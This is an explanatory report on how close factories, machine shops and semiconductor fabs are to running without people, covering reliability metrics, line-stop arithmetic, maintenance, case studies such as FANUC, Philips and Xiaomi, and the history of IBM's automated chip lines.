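# How close factories, chip plants, power systems and mines are to running without people

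## What it means to run a factory without people, and how to measure it

Industrial automation means using machines to do physical work and to control it. Most large factories have automated part of their work, and some now run for hours or days with nobody on the production floor. Engineers call a plant, or part of a plant, that runs this way a lights-out or dark factory, because machines can work without lighting.

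The ambition to run factories without people goes back to the 1980s, when numerical control, in which a stored program steers a machine tool, seemed to offer production around the clock. *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) attributes decades of stalled attempts to high costs and immature sensors. Some companies succeeded despite these problems, including the Japanese robot maker FANUC, which has run lights-out production since 2001, according to Machine Design's *Full Automation* (2023).

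The term covers arrangements that may have little in common except that no one is in the room. The definition in Siemens' *Lights-out factory* excludes human intervention on site but allows people to monitor the factory remotely, receive alerts and intervene. Siemens, which sells software for such plants, also uses "lights-sparse" for a factory in which only certain operations or areas run without people on site. A claim that a factory runs without people therefore means little unless we know which people are absent and for how long.

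### The layers of human work

People in and around a plant move material, run machines, supervise and schedule, inspect the product, and maintain the equipment. Others, mostly outside the plant, supply its energy and parts and build its replacement machines. US employment figures give a rough idea of the size of each of these layers of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A look at manufacturing occupations for National Manufacturing Day* (2025) puts manufacturing employment at about 12.8 million jobs in May 2024 and lists the fifteen largest occupations. All but one, sales, fit into the layers as follows.

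| Layer | Occupations | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Moving material | Hand labourers and material movers; shipping and inventory clerks; industrial truck operators | 818,000 |
| Running machines and assembling | Assemblers of all kinds; packaging machine operators; welders; machinists | 2,168,000 |
| Supervising and scheduling | First-line supervisors; general and operations managers | 750,000 |
| Inspecting | Inspectors, testers, sorters and weighers | 377,000 |
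| Maintaining | Industrial machinery mechanics; general maintenance and repair workers | 430,000 |
| Designing production | Industrial engineers | 237,000 |

The fifteen occupations make up only about 39% of manufacturing jobs, so every row is a minimum. Energy has no row because power station crews work in another industry. People who build machine tools are included, but as assemblers and machinists in other companies' factories.

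"No one on the floor" usually means that a factory has automated the work in the top two rows of the table. Conveyors and driverless trucks carry the parts, and robot arms load the machines. Roughly three million of the jobs in the table are of this kind. A plant can automate all of that work and still keep its inspectors. Machine Design cites a Philips razor factory in the Netherlands that had 128 robots and nine quality assurance workers. A plant can also move its supervisors to a control room in another city. Mechanics and repair workers hold only a little over 3% of manufacturing jobs, but a factory that no longer needed most of its other workers could still stop within days without them.

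### Measures of independence from people

An intervention is any event that needs a person to act, on site or remotely, before work can continue. Unattended running time is how long a system works before it needs an intervention. The number of interventions per hour is the inverse of the average unattended running time, so a machine that averages 50 hours between interventions needs 0.02 per hour.

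The chip industry has an unusually careful vocabulary for this. Its trade association, SEMI, first published a standard called E10 in 1986, and the current version sorts a machine's time into six mutually exclusive states. Weidman (2009), in *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment*, explains how E10 divides unplanned interruptions. An assist is a stop that an operator or a host computer can clear without replacing anything except specified consumables. Any other unplanned interruption is a failure. Interrupts are the sum of the two, so their rates add:

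1/MTBI = 1/MTBA + 1/MTBF

where the three terms stand for the mean time between interrupts, assists and failures. Suppose a machine fails every 250 hours and jams every 50. It then needs attention about every 42 hours, and a brochure that quotes only the 250 hides most of the trouble. Even the mean time between interrupts does not quite measure dependence on people. A computer may clear some of the assists, which helps. On the other side of the ledger, somebody may have to refill a hopper or empty a bin on schedule, and E10 does not count a planned visit as an interrupt.

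Availability is the share of time a machine is able to work. In its simplest form, it is the mean time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the mean repair time. Planned servicing lowers it further. Robinson's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* describes four definitions that chip factories might use for different purposes. For one machine that deposits thin metal films on wafers, Weidman reports a specification of 250 hours between failures and more than 85% availability. Typical availability was 90%, with planned maintenance taking about 7% of the time.

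A machine can have high availability and still need constant attendance. One that runs for 99 minutes and then needs a minute of help is 99% available, but a worker has to stay on the floor all night to keep it going. A machine that runs for 990 hours and then needs ten hours of repair has the same availability, yet it can run alone for weeks.

Weidman separates the mean time to repair, which covers the work and the tests after it, from the mean time to restore, which also includes delays such as waiting for a technician. The two may be close in an attended plant. But if a sensor slips out of place at ten in the evening in a dark factory and the crew arrives at six the next morning, the time to restore is just over eight hours, even if the repair takes ten minutes.

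The remaining measure is people per unit of output, though hours of human work per unit is better. The result depends on which workers are included. An operator who remotely watches ten plants adds a tenth of an hour to each plant for every hour of the shift. If nobody else works at a plant, leaving that operator out wrongly reduces its total to zero. The error can be largest with teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot from elsewhere, because the work may take as many human hours as before even though the site is empty.

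### Why a long line stops so often

Suppose a line has N machines in a row, each of which needs a person once every m hours of running on average, and the whole line stops when any machine stops. Each machine needs a person at a rate of 1/m per hour. If the machines are independent and their rates are constant, the rates add up, a result that Auburn University's *INSY 7380 Reference* sets as an exercise. The line then needs a person every m/N hours on average, and the probability that it runs for t hours without a stop is exp(−Nt/m).

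In a line of 100 machines with m = 1,000 hours, each machine looks excellent on its own, averaging about six weeks of continuous running between calls. But the line stops every 10 hours on average. It has a probability of exp(−0.8), or about 45%, of getting through an 8-hour night, so the crew finds it stopped on more than half of all mornings.

For a line of 100 machines to average one stop every 30 days (720 hours), each machine has to run for an average of 72,000 hours, a little over eight years, before needing help. Even then, the line would get through any particular 30 days without a stop only 37% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require machines that need help once in 160 years on average.

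| Hours between interventions, per machine (m) | Average time between line stops (100 machines) | Chance of an 8-hour night without a stop | Chance of 30 days without a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.5 hours | 4% | practically none |
| 1,000 | 10 hours | 45% | practically none |
| 10,000 | 100 hours | 92% | 0.07% |
| 72,000 | 30 days | 99% | 37% |
| 1,400,000 | 19 months | 99.9% | 95% |

The top row uses the specification that Weidman reports, and it counts failures but not assists. A real fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) does not link 100 such machines in one unbroken row, so the figure only illustrates the arithmetic.

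How much the line produces depends on how long each stop lasts. MIT's *Manufacturing Systems Analysis Lectures 6-9* present a formula by Buzacott for a line with no storage between machines. If all the machines have equal operation times, the share of time in which the line produces is 1 divided by (1 + the sum, over all machines, of average repair time divided by average running time between failures). For 100 machines that each run 1,000 hours between failures and take one hour to repair, the share is 1/1.1, or 91%. If nobody is there and the wait for repair lengthens the average stop to eight hours, the same machines produce only 1/1.8, or 56%, of the time.

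*Manufacturing Systems Overview* (Gershwin, 2018) describes a Hewlett-Packard printer line designed with 100 process steps and almost no buffer space because planners estimated that each machine was about 99% efficient. If "efficient" means available, then by Buzacott's formula the line would produce only half the time.

Real plants don't fully meet the two assumptions behind the 45%, that machines fail independently and at a constant rate. A dip in the power supply or a bad batch of steel can stop twenty machines at once. For the same total number of machine stops, this clustering leaves more nights without a stop and makes the bad nights much worse. Worn cutting tools are also more likely to fail than new ones, and the exponential formula leaves this out. A crew that changes worn tools every afternoon can therefore do better than 45%, and a plant that neglects them will do worse.

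The calculation also leaves out buffers, the stores of half-finished parts between machines. A buffer lets one machine carry on while its neighbor is down, until the buffer runs empty or full. A small buffer can cover a five-minute repair, but if the repair has to wait for morning, the buffer must hold a night's work. At the Hewlett-Packard line's nine seconds per operation, that is 3,200 parts between each pair of adjacent machines. Buffers protect output, but the number of interventions stays about the same.

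Spare machines do more. According to the US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a parallel system fails only when all its components fail. If each of the 100 machines has a twin that can do the whole job alone, and both run at once, the chance of an unbroken night rises from 45% to over 99%. But the plant now has 200 machines that can break down, and on an average morning one or two of them are waiting for a mechanic. Without repairs, the spares get a line through a night or a weekend but do very little for a month. After 30 days without a mechanic, the chance that all 100 pairs still have a working machine is almost zero. By then about half of the individual machines have failed, and in about a quarter of the pairs both have.

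### Three kinds of maintenance

Long unattended running therefore depends mainly on who maintains the machines, and when. *Research Suggests Significant Benefits to Investing in Advanced Machinery Maintenance*, from the US standards institute NIST, uses a car to explain the options. Preventive maintenance is done on a schedule, like an oil change every three months or 3,000 miles. Predictive maintenance uses data to decide when work is needed, as when a newer car tracks several variables and indicates when to change the oil. In a factory, the data may be temperature, noise or vibration. Corrective maintenance, which NIST calls reactive, is repair after something breaks or the product drifts out of specification.

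In NIST's survey of US manufacturers, maintenance was on average 45.7% corrective, 31.8% preventive and 17.3% predictive. *Economics of Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance* (Thomas and Weiss, 2020) uses the same survey to estimate that the industries covered spent $57.3 billion on machinery maintenance in 2016 and lost $119.1 billion, mostly in sales, to problems that better maintenance could have prevented. The quarter of plants that relied most on corrective maintenance had 3.3 times the downtime of the quarter that relied on it least. Among plants that did mostly preventive and predictive maintenance, the half that relied more on predictive maintenance had 15% less downtime. These are correlations, and a well-run plant may both buy sensors and break down less for other reasons. The survey also had no responses from makers of food, textiles or chemicals.

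For a dark factory, scheduled, predictive and corrective maintenance differ mainly in timing. A manager can put scheduled work into the day shift. Corrective work comes at any hour, but a good prediction lets the manager move a repair from the night to the day. Unattended running time then goes up, although the hours of human work may hardly fall. Singh adds that many systems sold as predictive are just dashboards with no way to act on the equipment, so someone in the building still has to read them.

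### The removal test

All these measures show how rarely a plant needs people, but not whether it could run without them altogether. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a blunt test for this in *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her removal test is to suppose that every human stops working in a sector and estimate how much output the sector would lose.

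Cotra says that every major sector, now and at any time in the past, would lose 100% of its output without people. Modern farmers have far more machinery than farmers had in the year 1000, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and everyone would still starve. Taking away the machines and keeping the people would cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive, so a sector can depend on machines for nearly all its output and still produce nothing without people.

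Cotra marks three thresholds:

- **Adequacy:** the loss from removing humans first drops below 100%. Machines alone produce something, however slowly and badly.
- **Parity:** losing the machines hurts more than losing the humans. People may still be better at many of the tasks.
- **Supremacy:** removing the humans raises output. Chess is already there, since a person who teams up with a strong chess program can at best defer to it.

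Parity cannot come before adequacy, because no loss is greater than 100%. Parity also depends on which machines or software the comparison removes. Cotra's version removes the AI systems. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) compares firing all the humans with going back to the AI of 2020. The choice matters a good deal in a factory, because the plants of 2020 were already full of robots and automatic controllers, and giving those up would be a far greater loss than giving up the software of the past six years.

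The removal test also shows why 99% and 100% automation differ in kind. If a plant with 100 workers automates 99 of their jobs, output per worker rises a hundredfold, and by ordinary standards the plant is almost fully automatic. But if the last worker replaces seized bearings, the removal test still gives a loss of 100%, because that job is a weak link, a task that nobody can skip or substitute. Automating it saves only one more wage, but it allows the plant to produce without people. Full automation also removes the limit that the supply of workers puts on the number of plants. At 99% automation, the same workforce can staff at most a hundred times as many plants as it could with no automation, and at 99.9%, a thousand times as many.

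The length of the absence matters as well. Remove the people for one night and the 100-machine line has a 45% chance of finishing its work. Remove them for a month and it stops. Over years the spare parts run out, and then the people who make the parts and run the power stations count as well. Cotra appears to have lasting output in mind: the post judges that AI research had not reached adequacy, on the ground that AI agents left to themselves would probably get stuck and progress would halt within weeks. By that standard a machine shop that works through a weekend's stock of metal blanks has not reached adequacy either. Stretched to the whole economy and to an absence without end, the test becomes the question of self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to maintain and copy themselves if all humans were gone, which Cotra thinks nearly imminent and the journalist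 Timothy B. Lee thinks may never happen, in the debate between Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

Nobody is likely to see a sector reach adequacy, the point at which machines can only just do the work without people. Planned Obsolescence points out that no one would hand AI research over to machines as soon as they reached that point, and a factory owner has even less reason to. The evidence has to come from how long one layer of one plant ran without people, and what stopped it.

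## Running ordinary production lines unattended

Machine shops have the longest record of production with nobody on the floor. According to TWI, a British engineering research institute, operators first loaded their machines at the end of the day shift and left them to finish the job. Automatic feeding later let the machines keep going. Small firms still work this way. John Hill, whose company makes steel molds for plastic parts, told Michigan Public (2011) that the operators go home at the end of the shift while their machines keep running in an empty building. The company employed about 30 people, and unattended cutting was only part of its business.

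Larger plants have extended unattended running from overnight to a whole weekend. *Building autonomous factories to solve the labor scarcity challenge* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger, reports that the German aircraft engine maker MTU has an airfoil line that can run by itself for up to 66 hours, roughly Friday evening to Monday noon. Seisanzai Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019) reports up to 72 hours at a Japanese machine-tool plant that had automated loading and the collection of metal chips and cutting oil. Both figures are maximums, and a typical run may be much shorter.

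### FANUC's month without people

The most famous claim in the field is of a run ten times as long, at FANUC's factory near Mount Fuji, where robots supposedly build about 50 other robots a day for a month unsupervised. *No lights, no workers* (Lam, 2025) traces the story to a CNN Money report and dates the month-long runs to 2003. Trade publications still repeat it, including Manufacturing Dive and Machine Design, whose article *Barely There* attributes it only to "one estimate".

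The 30-day figure has some basis. *Direct input and output system* (Kusuda, 2008) describes a FANUC manufacturing system designed to run unattended for 720 hours (30 days) without stopping. Kusuda credits much of this to a material-handling system by Tetsuro Mori of Seibu Electric, which most reports had ignored because they focused on the robots. The account is based on an interview with Mori, so it is an insider's description of the design, not a record of what the factory did in any given month.

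The blog post *Turning the lights off on OEMs* (GlobalSpec, 2015) repeated the claim, and one reader objected that making 50 robots a day for 30 days would leave 1,500 finished robots in the building. At a guessed cost of €15,000 each, that is €22.5 million of stock, and someone would still have to supply a month of components. This is a strong objection to month-long unattended robot assembly, but a weaker one to machining parts, which are smaller and cheaper to store.

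FANUC describes its factories as much less automated than popular accounts suggest. Its *Introduction of Factories* says the machining factories can run unmanned for long hours, "including nights and weekends". But workers still assemble the heavy parts of its molding and wire-cutting machines, alongside collaborative robots (robots that can safely share a workspace with people). The sheet-metal factory is more automated. *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* dates it to 2000 and describes automated cutting, bending, welding and painting in its first building.

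FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes how the factory's unattended production works. Driverless vehicles carry parts between stages. Robots pick raw castings out of bins with an electromagnet or a vacuum gripper, and change fingers to suit the part. Thirteen cells, each with four to six machine tools and the same number of robots, then cut the castings. A camera finds each part, and a gripper adjusts to its size and loads it. If the camera fails to find the part, the system tries again instead of stopping, which avoids many interventions and loses only a few seconds. The company says visual inspection and checking screws remain hard to automate. The factory also controls its temperature partly to prevent heatstroke, so people evidently work there.

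An unattended weekend is much less of a problem for parallel cells than for the long single line in the previous section. If each of the thirteen cells runs for an average of 200 hours before it needs a person, the chance that all of them run through a 62-hour weekend is only about 2%. But if a stopped cell doesn't hold up the others, the factory still makes about 86% of what it would have made without any stops.

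### Philips's razor plant

The Dutch razor factory known for its 128 robots, in the town of Drachten, also has many workers. Markoff (2012), who visited it, reports in *Skilled Work, Without the Worker* that it has "several dozen workers per shift", with three shifts a day all year round, which means well over a hundred people on the payroll. The nine or so quality workers often cited may be real, but they can only be part of the staff.

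Industrial Automation India's *A Future-Proof Assembly Concept for High-End Razors* reports that the whole Drachten site has 1,500 employees and makes nearly eight million shavers a year. Philips also has a research and development center there, so many of those employees may not work in shaver production.

Markoff reports that Drachten had about a tenth as many workers as Philips's plant in Zhuhai, where people assembled shavers by hand. But Industrial Automation India puts the Zhuhai plant's output at 20 million shavers a year, two and a half times Drachten's. If the figures are from roughly the same period, a worker at Drachten produced about four times as many shavers as one in Zhuhai, not ten. The products also differ, since the Dutch shavers have three heads and the Chinese ones have two.

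### Chinese dark factories

*「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (People's Daily Online, September 2026) described a Shenyang Machine Tool plant at ten in the evening. Driverless vehicles carried parts to more than ten large machining centers, robot arms clamped them, and hardly anyone was in sight. The company has converted three of its plants this way. The account comes from state media and relies on a company manager for its figures, but it is believable because the work is the same kind of machining that FANUC runs unattended at night. The plant's software watches important areas for open flames and smoking, which shows that the plant is not always empty.

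The same article describes an ore-processing plant of the steel company Ansteel, where the workers have left the building but still control production from a center two kilometers away.

Reports on car and appliance plants give production speeds but few details about staffing. Lam, citing China Daily, reports that Xiaomi's electric car factory has over 700 robots and finishes a car every 76 seconds with few workers in sight. In most car plants, robots do most of the work in the body shop, where they weld rigid steel panels, but people still fit much of the wiring and trim, so the body shop is a poor guide to the whole factory. At Xiaomi's appliance plant in Wuhan, which makes an air conditioner every 6.5 seconds, All About Industries mentions "very few workers and engineers". Lam also reports that the manufacturer Changying Precision replaced 90% of its workforce with machines, which would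 still leave one worker in ten.

### Auditing one claim

Accounts of Xiaomi's phone factory in the Changping district of Beijing conflict, which makes it a good case for an audit. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* describes a plant with no human workers on site. When it opened, Xinhua's *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing* (2024) reported only that robotic systems did "the majority of the work". Xiaomi's founder Lei Jun claimed in a video, quoted by New Atlas, that "100% of the key processes are automated", but this does not show how many other processes there are. The company puts overall automation at 81%, a figure Schmidt repeats in *Factory visit at Xiaomi* after a tour at the company's invitation. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* adds that people still do supervision and maintenance, so the audit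 has to establish what work remains for them.

- What is the 81% a share of? It could be process steps, machines or working hours. If it means steps, people do about one step in five on every phone.
- How many hours does the line run with nobody present? Round-the-clock production does not settle this, because a plant can also do it with three shifts of workers. An auditor needs a log of every intervention, with its time and cause. If some steps are manual, the line can run alone only until half-finished phones fill the space in front of the first of them. At full capacity, each of the 11 lines completes a phone about every 35 seconds, so an eight-hour night would pile up some 830 phones per line.
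- Who works remotely? Engineers who watch screens and clear faults from another building belong in the count of hours per phone.
- Which contractors come in? Cleaners, security guards, truck drivers and technicians from equipment suppliers may not appear on Xiaomi's payroll. Schmidt describes the manufacturing technology as completely self-developed, in which case many of the technicians may be Xiaomi's own engineers, employed in a different department.
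- When does maintenance happen? A plant that runs dark all night may depend on a large crew every morning. The auditor should ask for the crew's hours and for the share of repairs that could not wait.
- How much of the product does the claim cover? The factory assembles flagship and folding phones. Other factories make the chips and other components, and the ten million phones a year are less than a tenth of what Xiaomi sells.
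- Does the output match the claim? Ten million a year is one phone every 3.15 seconds, as SlashGear points out, not one per second. Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, gives a slower rate, which would come to about 5.3 million a year if it applies to the whole plant. The ten million is also a capacity, and actual production may be lower.

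The published evidence indicates that the assembly plant is highly automated but still has people on site. The table covers the most basic of these questions for the other plants as well.

| Plant | What machines do without people | Who is still there | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC, machining | Feeding, cutting, deburring and some measuring, on nights and weekends | Staff for the inspections that resist automation; assembly workers in other factories | The company: FANUC |
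| MTU, airfoils | A whole production process for up to 66 hours | Unclear | A consultancy: Roland Berger |
| Philips, Drachten | Most shaver assembly | Several dozen workers per shift in 2012 | A visiting reporter: Markoff |
| Xiaomi, phones | 81% of production, by the company's measure | Supervisors and maintenance staff | The company, repeated by Schmidt and SlashGear |
| Shenyang Machine Tool | Transport, loading and cutting at night | Few people at night | State media: People's Daily Online |

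### Why metal parts are easy and cables are hard

A conventional industrial robot repeats stored movements very precisely. This works if each part is where the program expects it, so engineers build clamps or trays, called fixtures, that hold every part in the same position. Rigid parts suit this method because six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, describe where a part is. A cable can bend anywhere along its length, so no short list of numbers describes it, and its shape changes as soon as the gripper touches it. Fabrics, soft seals and hoses cause the same problem.

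Robots can handle some flexible parts. One that Markoff saw in Drachten repeatedly put three bends into two connector wires and slipped them into tiny holes, which it could do because the wires never varied. That reliability requires a rigid process. EFFRA's *Consumer goods sector*, a research project's description of the Drachten lines, explains that the order of the steps cannot change and that the parts can differ only slightly in shape.

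Product variety limits how long a line can run unattended, even when every machine is reliable. If a worker has to change the fixtures after each four-hour batch, the line cannot run alone for more than four hours. Singh finds that the convincing lights-out results come from high-volume, low-variety work, such as a cell that makes one part for weeks. Firms with short runs rarely recover the cost of the extra sensors, automatic inspection and integration. Siemens similarly says a lights-out factory is easy to implement for a standard product on a fixed schedule but harder when customers can order many variants.

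Feeding and unloading are less obvious obstacles. A machine tool that takes ten minutes per part needs 396 blanks to run for MTU's 66 hours and 4,320 for FANUC's 30 days. A handling system has to store the blanks, present them one at a time and take the finished parts away, which is why Kusuda gives it so much credit. The waste also has to be removed, because steel chips can clog an otherwise working machine.

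Quality problems can also go unnoticed overnight. If a tool chips at ten in the evening and no sensor detects it, the same machine, making one part every ten minutes, will have made 60 bad parts by eight the next morning. In *Working Without Workers*, a press article on lights-out plants, a Mr. Sodhi describes a company whose staff arrived in the morning to find "things all over the floor" and a quarter's profit lost in one night. In a survey reported by Supply Chain Management Review, manufacturers ranked undetected quality problems as the second-biggest obstacle to lights-out production, after cost.

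### Three retreats

General Motors tried to build lights-out plants in the 1980s. The attempt is now best remembered for robots that painted themselves instead of the cars, an anecdote that a GlobalSpec blog post retold some thirty years later. Singh blames that decade's failures on immature sensors, which would explain the mistake, since a robot that cannot detect whether a car is in front of it will paint whatever is there.

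IBM built a lights-out keyboard plant in Texas in 1980 and later shut it because the fixed tooling could not adapt to product variations, according to Lux Research's *Lights-Out Manufacturing*. IBM had also hoped to assemble printers without people, but Steve Ward, who ran its industrial business, said in *Working Without Workers* that getting "the last person out cost a ton of money" and that the company could spend it better elsewhere.

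Tesla repeated parts of both mistakes on its Model 3 assembly line. It pulled back in 2018, when its chief executive, Elon Musk, conceded that "humans are underrated" (Jackes 2026, *High-Volume Discrete Manufacturing AI*). One robot was meant to lay fiberglass mats on battery packs. Musk told investors that May that machines are bad at picking up pieces of fluff and that human hands are far better at it. Six years earlier, Markoff had listed placing fiberglass panels in cars among the jobs robots could not yet do.

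Jackes claims that the last 10% of unusual cases consumes 60–70% of an automation budget. The figure deserves some suspicion because it comes from a software vendor whose pitch is to keep a small night crew, but IBM's experience points the same way. Vijay Narayan of the consultancy Cognizant similarly said in SupplyChainBrain's *Factories Minus People* that going from 75% to 98% automation might bring large gains while people remain cheaper for some of the remaining tasks. A factory owner can rationally stop automating at that point. By the removal test, though, the factory may produce nothing without those remaining workers.

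Since 2018, more factory tasks have become easy to automate. Cameras and adjustable grippers let the Tsukuba cells accept castings jumbled in a bin, where an older robot would have needed a fixture. According to Roland Berger, mobile robots have taken over much of the transport inside factories. Automatic setup systems now let some machining and molding plants change products without a person. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes robots changing the jaws that hold the work in a lathe. Car makers are also trying out humanoid robots. Progress on the harder tasks has been much slower. In 2012 the roboticist Bran Ferren told Markoff that robots still struggled to wiggle a radiator into place or slip a hose on, and in April 2026 Roland Berger still listed cables, tubes and packaging materials as limits on automated assembly.

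### What the statistics and forecasts measure

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%. The federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

Robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, shows how far this is from replacing the workforce. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* gives the federation's newest figures, for 2025:

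| Country or region | Robots per 10,000 employees |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 873 |
| Germany | 469 |
| Japan | 452 |
| United States | 323 |
| China | 193 |
| World | 152 |

Even South Korea has more than nine factory workers for every robot, and the world has about 66. Robot density also depends heavily on how workers are counted. *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (International Federation of Robotics, 2024) ranked China third, with 470 robots per 10,000 workers, a figure that articles about dark factories, including Lam's, still quote. In 2026 the federation used updated Chinese employment data and put the country 22nd, with a density of 166 for 2024, because the new data counted more workers and not because China had fewer robots.

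Robot density doesn't measure unattended running time either. A welding robot counts the same whether it works alone all weekend or has an operator beside it all day. China's official tally of "smart factories" has a similar weakness. People's Daily Online reports more than 56,000 at the basic level and 15 at the highest, but these levels grade smart manufacturing and don't show how many plants run without people.

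In a report published on February 16, 2021, the research firm Gartner forecast that by 2025, 60% of manufacturers would have "more than two completely lights-out processes", as quoted in Dassault Systèmes' *Gartner ® Report*. A company could meet that threshold with an overnight lathe, an automatic warehouse and a paint booth while hundreds of people worked in the rest of the building. A popular version of the forecast, which appears in *Autonomous Factories*, a page by the software vendor iFactory, is that 60% of manufacturers will adopt some form of lights-out production by 2026. This version changes the date and makes a few unattended processes sound like a way of running factories.

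Surveys suggest much slower adoption. *Lights-Out Factories?* (McKendrick, 2024) cites a poll by the US National Association of Manufacturers in which only about 7% of executives said their companies had extensively digitized their factory operations, and 15% expected to do so by 2026. Digitizing a factory is much easier than running it without people. In the survey reported by Supply Chain Management Review, 16% of respondents thought it very likely that they would introduce lights-out manufacturing within two years.

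## Making chips: moving and processing wafers without operators

Wafer fabs are far more automated than the factories in those surveys. In a modern fab, software chooses the next job for each machine, and vehicles on ceiling rails deliver the wafers. According to a paper that SEMI published around 2021, full automation is the norm in fabs, meaning that they process products "with minimum human interaction". Many people still work in them, though. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, and 24,917 of them were technicians.

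### One batch on its way through the fab

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon on which process tools deposit, pattern and etch one layer after another, over hundreds of steps. Up to 25 wafers travel together as a lot, in a sealed plastic box with a door at the front (a front-opening unified pod, or FOUP). The main control program, the manufacturing execution system (MES), stores the list of steps for every product and records each lot's progress.

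When a lot leaves a furnace that has grown oxide on its wafers, for example, several tools may be able to do the next step listed in the MES. Automatic dispatching assigns lots to tools. When a tool is about to become free, a program ranks the waiting lots, typically by due date, priority and the length of the queues at later steps, and selects the top one. TSMC now uses AI in its dispatching. A keynote at the trade fair SEMICON Taiwan covered using reinforcement-learning agents, programs that improve by trial and error, to tune a fab's scheduling parameters.

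Automation World's *Making Every Chip Count* (2005) describes how a box of wafers reaches a tool at an IBM fab in East Fishkill, New York. A vehicle on an overhead monorail carries the box to the tool and lowers it on cables to the load port, a shelf at the front. A reader in the tool identifies the box by its radio tag from three to six inches away, a range short enough to avoid confusion with a box at the next machine.

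The software then checks that the tool is available and approved for this step, that its latest test wafers had the right film thickness and no stray particles or metal, and that its settings match an approved list. If every check passes, the tool receives its recipe, the set of temperatures, pressures, gas flows and times for the step. Recipe names may differ by a single character, so automatic selection keeps an operator from ruining a wafer lot by picking the wrong one.

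A robot arm takes the wafers out of the box, and the tool processes and returns them without exposing them to the room's air. The box then goes to a measuring tool, to the next process step or into storage. Chavet (2023), in *The Role of AI in Manufacturing*, divides a typical automated step at the memory maker Micron into much the same stages: pickup, delivery, validation, execution, process control and a report.

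### Correcting the next run and stopping a bad one

Tools drift as their parts wear and deposits build up inside them. Run-to-run control compensates by changing the recipe slightly between runs. Suppose a tool is expected to deposit 2 nanometers of film per second, so the recipe allows 50 seconds to reach a target of 100 nanometers. If the film measures 98 nanometers, the implied rate is 1.96 nanometers per second. A run of about 51 seconds would now hit the target if the measurement were exact, but part of the shortfall may be measurement error, so controllers usually correct only part of the way. A controller that averages the old and new rates would assume 1.98 and set the next run to 50.5 seconds.

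This is feedback, because the measurement changes how the same tool treats later wafers. In feedforward, the measurement changes how the next tool treats the same wafers. If a film is 3% too thick, for example, the tool that etches through it can run about 3% longer.

While a tool is working, fault detection software compares readings from sensors inside it with those from good runs. When they differ too much, the software can take the tool out of service, put the lot on hold and notify the staff. Chavet describes simple checks that run on a computer next to the tool, on data arriving up to a million times a second, and can shut the tool down automatically. Waiting for measurements would take much longer. If a tool processes a lot every hour and each measurement comes back four hours later, about four more lots will have gone through before anyone knows that the first was bad. TSMC also uses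 virtual metrology, which estimates measurements from the sensor data.

All of this depends on accurate measurements. If a tool measures film thickness 2% low, run-to-run control will make every film too thick while the charts show them on target. More often, a single false reading puts a good lot on hold. Well-designed automation measures the lot again and releases it, while older systems need a person to do this.

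Some holds require someone to decide whether to continue, rework or scrap the lot, and even a low rate of these holds means frequent decisions. IBM's East Fishkill fab could start 525 wafers a day, or 21 full lots of 25 (Spooner, 2005, *IBMs Chip Plant Elevates Automation*). If each lot goes through 500 operations, the fab carries out 10,500 operations a day. If 1% of those need a person, somebody has to act about every 14 minutes, day and night.

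### From Project SWIFT to East Fishkill

IBM automated almost an entire chip line at East Fishkill in the 1970s. In 1970 Bill Harding, who managed its manufacturing research group there, set a goal of turning a bare wafer into finished circuits in one day. This normally took more than a month, but machines worked on the wafer for less than 48 hours of that time, so it spent over 93% of the month waiting.

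Harding's group first cut the processing time to less than 15 hours, partly by leaving out cleaning steps that wafers didn't need if they moved on quickly. Their line, Project SWIFT, had five enclosures, each with all the equipment for one segment of the process. A monorail "taxi" carried single wafers between the enclosures and the machines that exposed the circuit patterns. A central computer tracked every wafer by its serial number and reacted when a process went out of specification. The engineers had first imagined a row of linked machines like a car assembly line, but they added buffers to allow for repairs. Only one operation, aligning the wafer with the pattern, still needed an operator.

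IBM ran the line continuously five times between mid-1974 and early 1975, once for 12 days. It averaged 58 wafers a day, 83% of its designed maximum. Each wafer took about 20 hours, 14 of them in processing. The yield, the share of chips that work, eventually equaled the conventional line's best. The main weakness was equipment reliability.

SWIFT took about five hours per patterned layer, and no fab has matched that since. The fastest modern fabs take 19 hours, and the industry average is 36. A chip with 60 layers would take 12.5 days at SWIFT's pace, 48 days in the fastest fabs and 90 days in an average one. This comparison somewhat overstates SWIFT's advantage, because its process was simpler and its wafers were much smaller. SWIFT also saved time by moving wafers one at a time. If a tool needs two minutes per wafer, a lot of 25 takes 50 minutes, and each wafer spends 48 of them waiting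 for the others.

In 1975 IBM canceled the computer for which it had planned a full-scale version of the line. Some of the equipment went into QTAT, another fast line at East Fishkill. Chip History's *Mihir on the History of Automation in the Semiconductor Industry* describes how Mihir Parikh took an idea from QTAT to Hewlett-Packard and developed a portable clean wafer enclosure with a standard mechanical interface. Such enclosures took about 20 years to become the industry standard.

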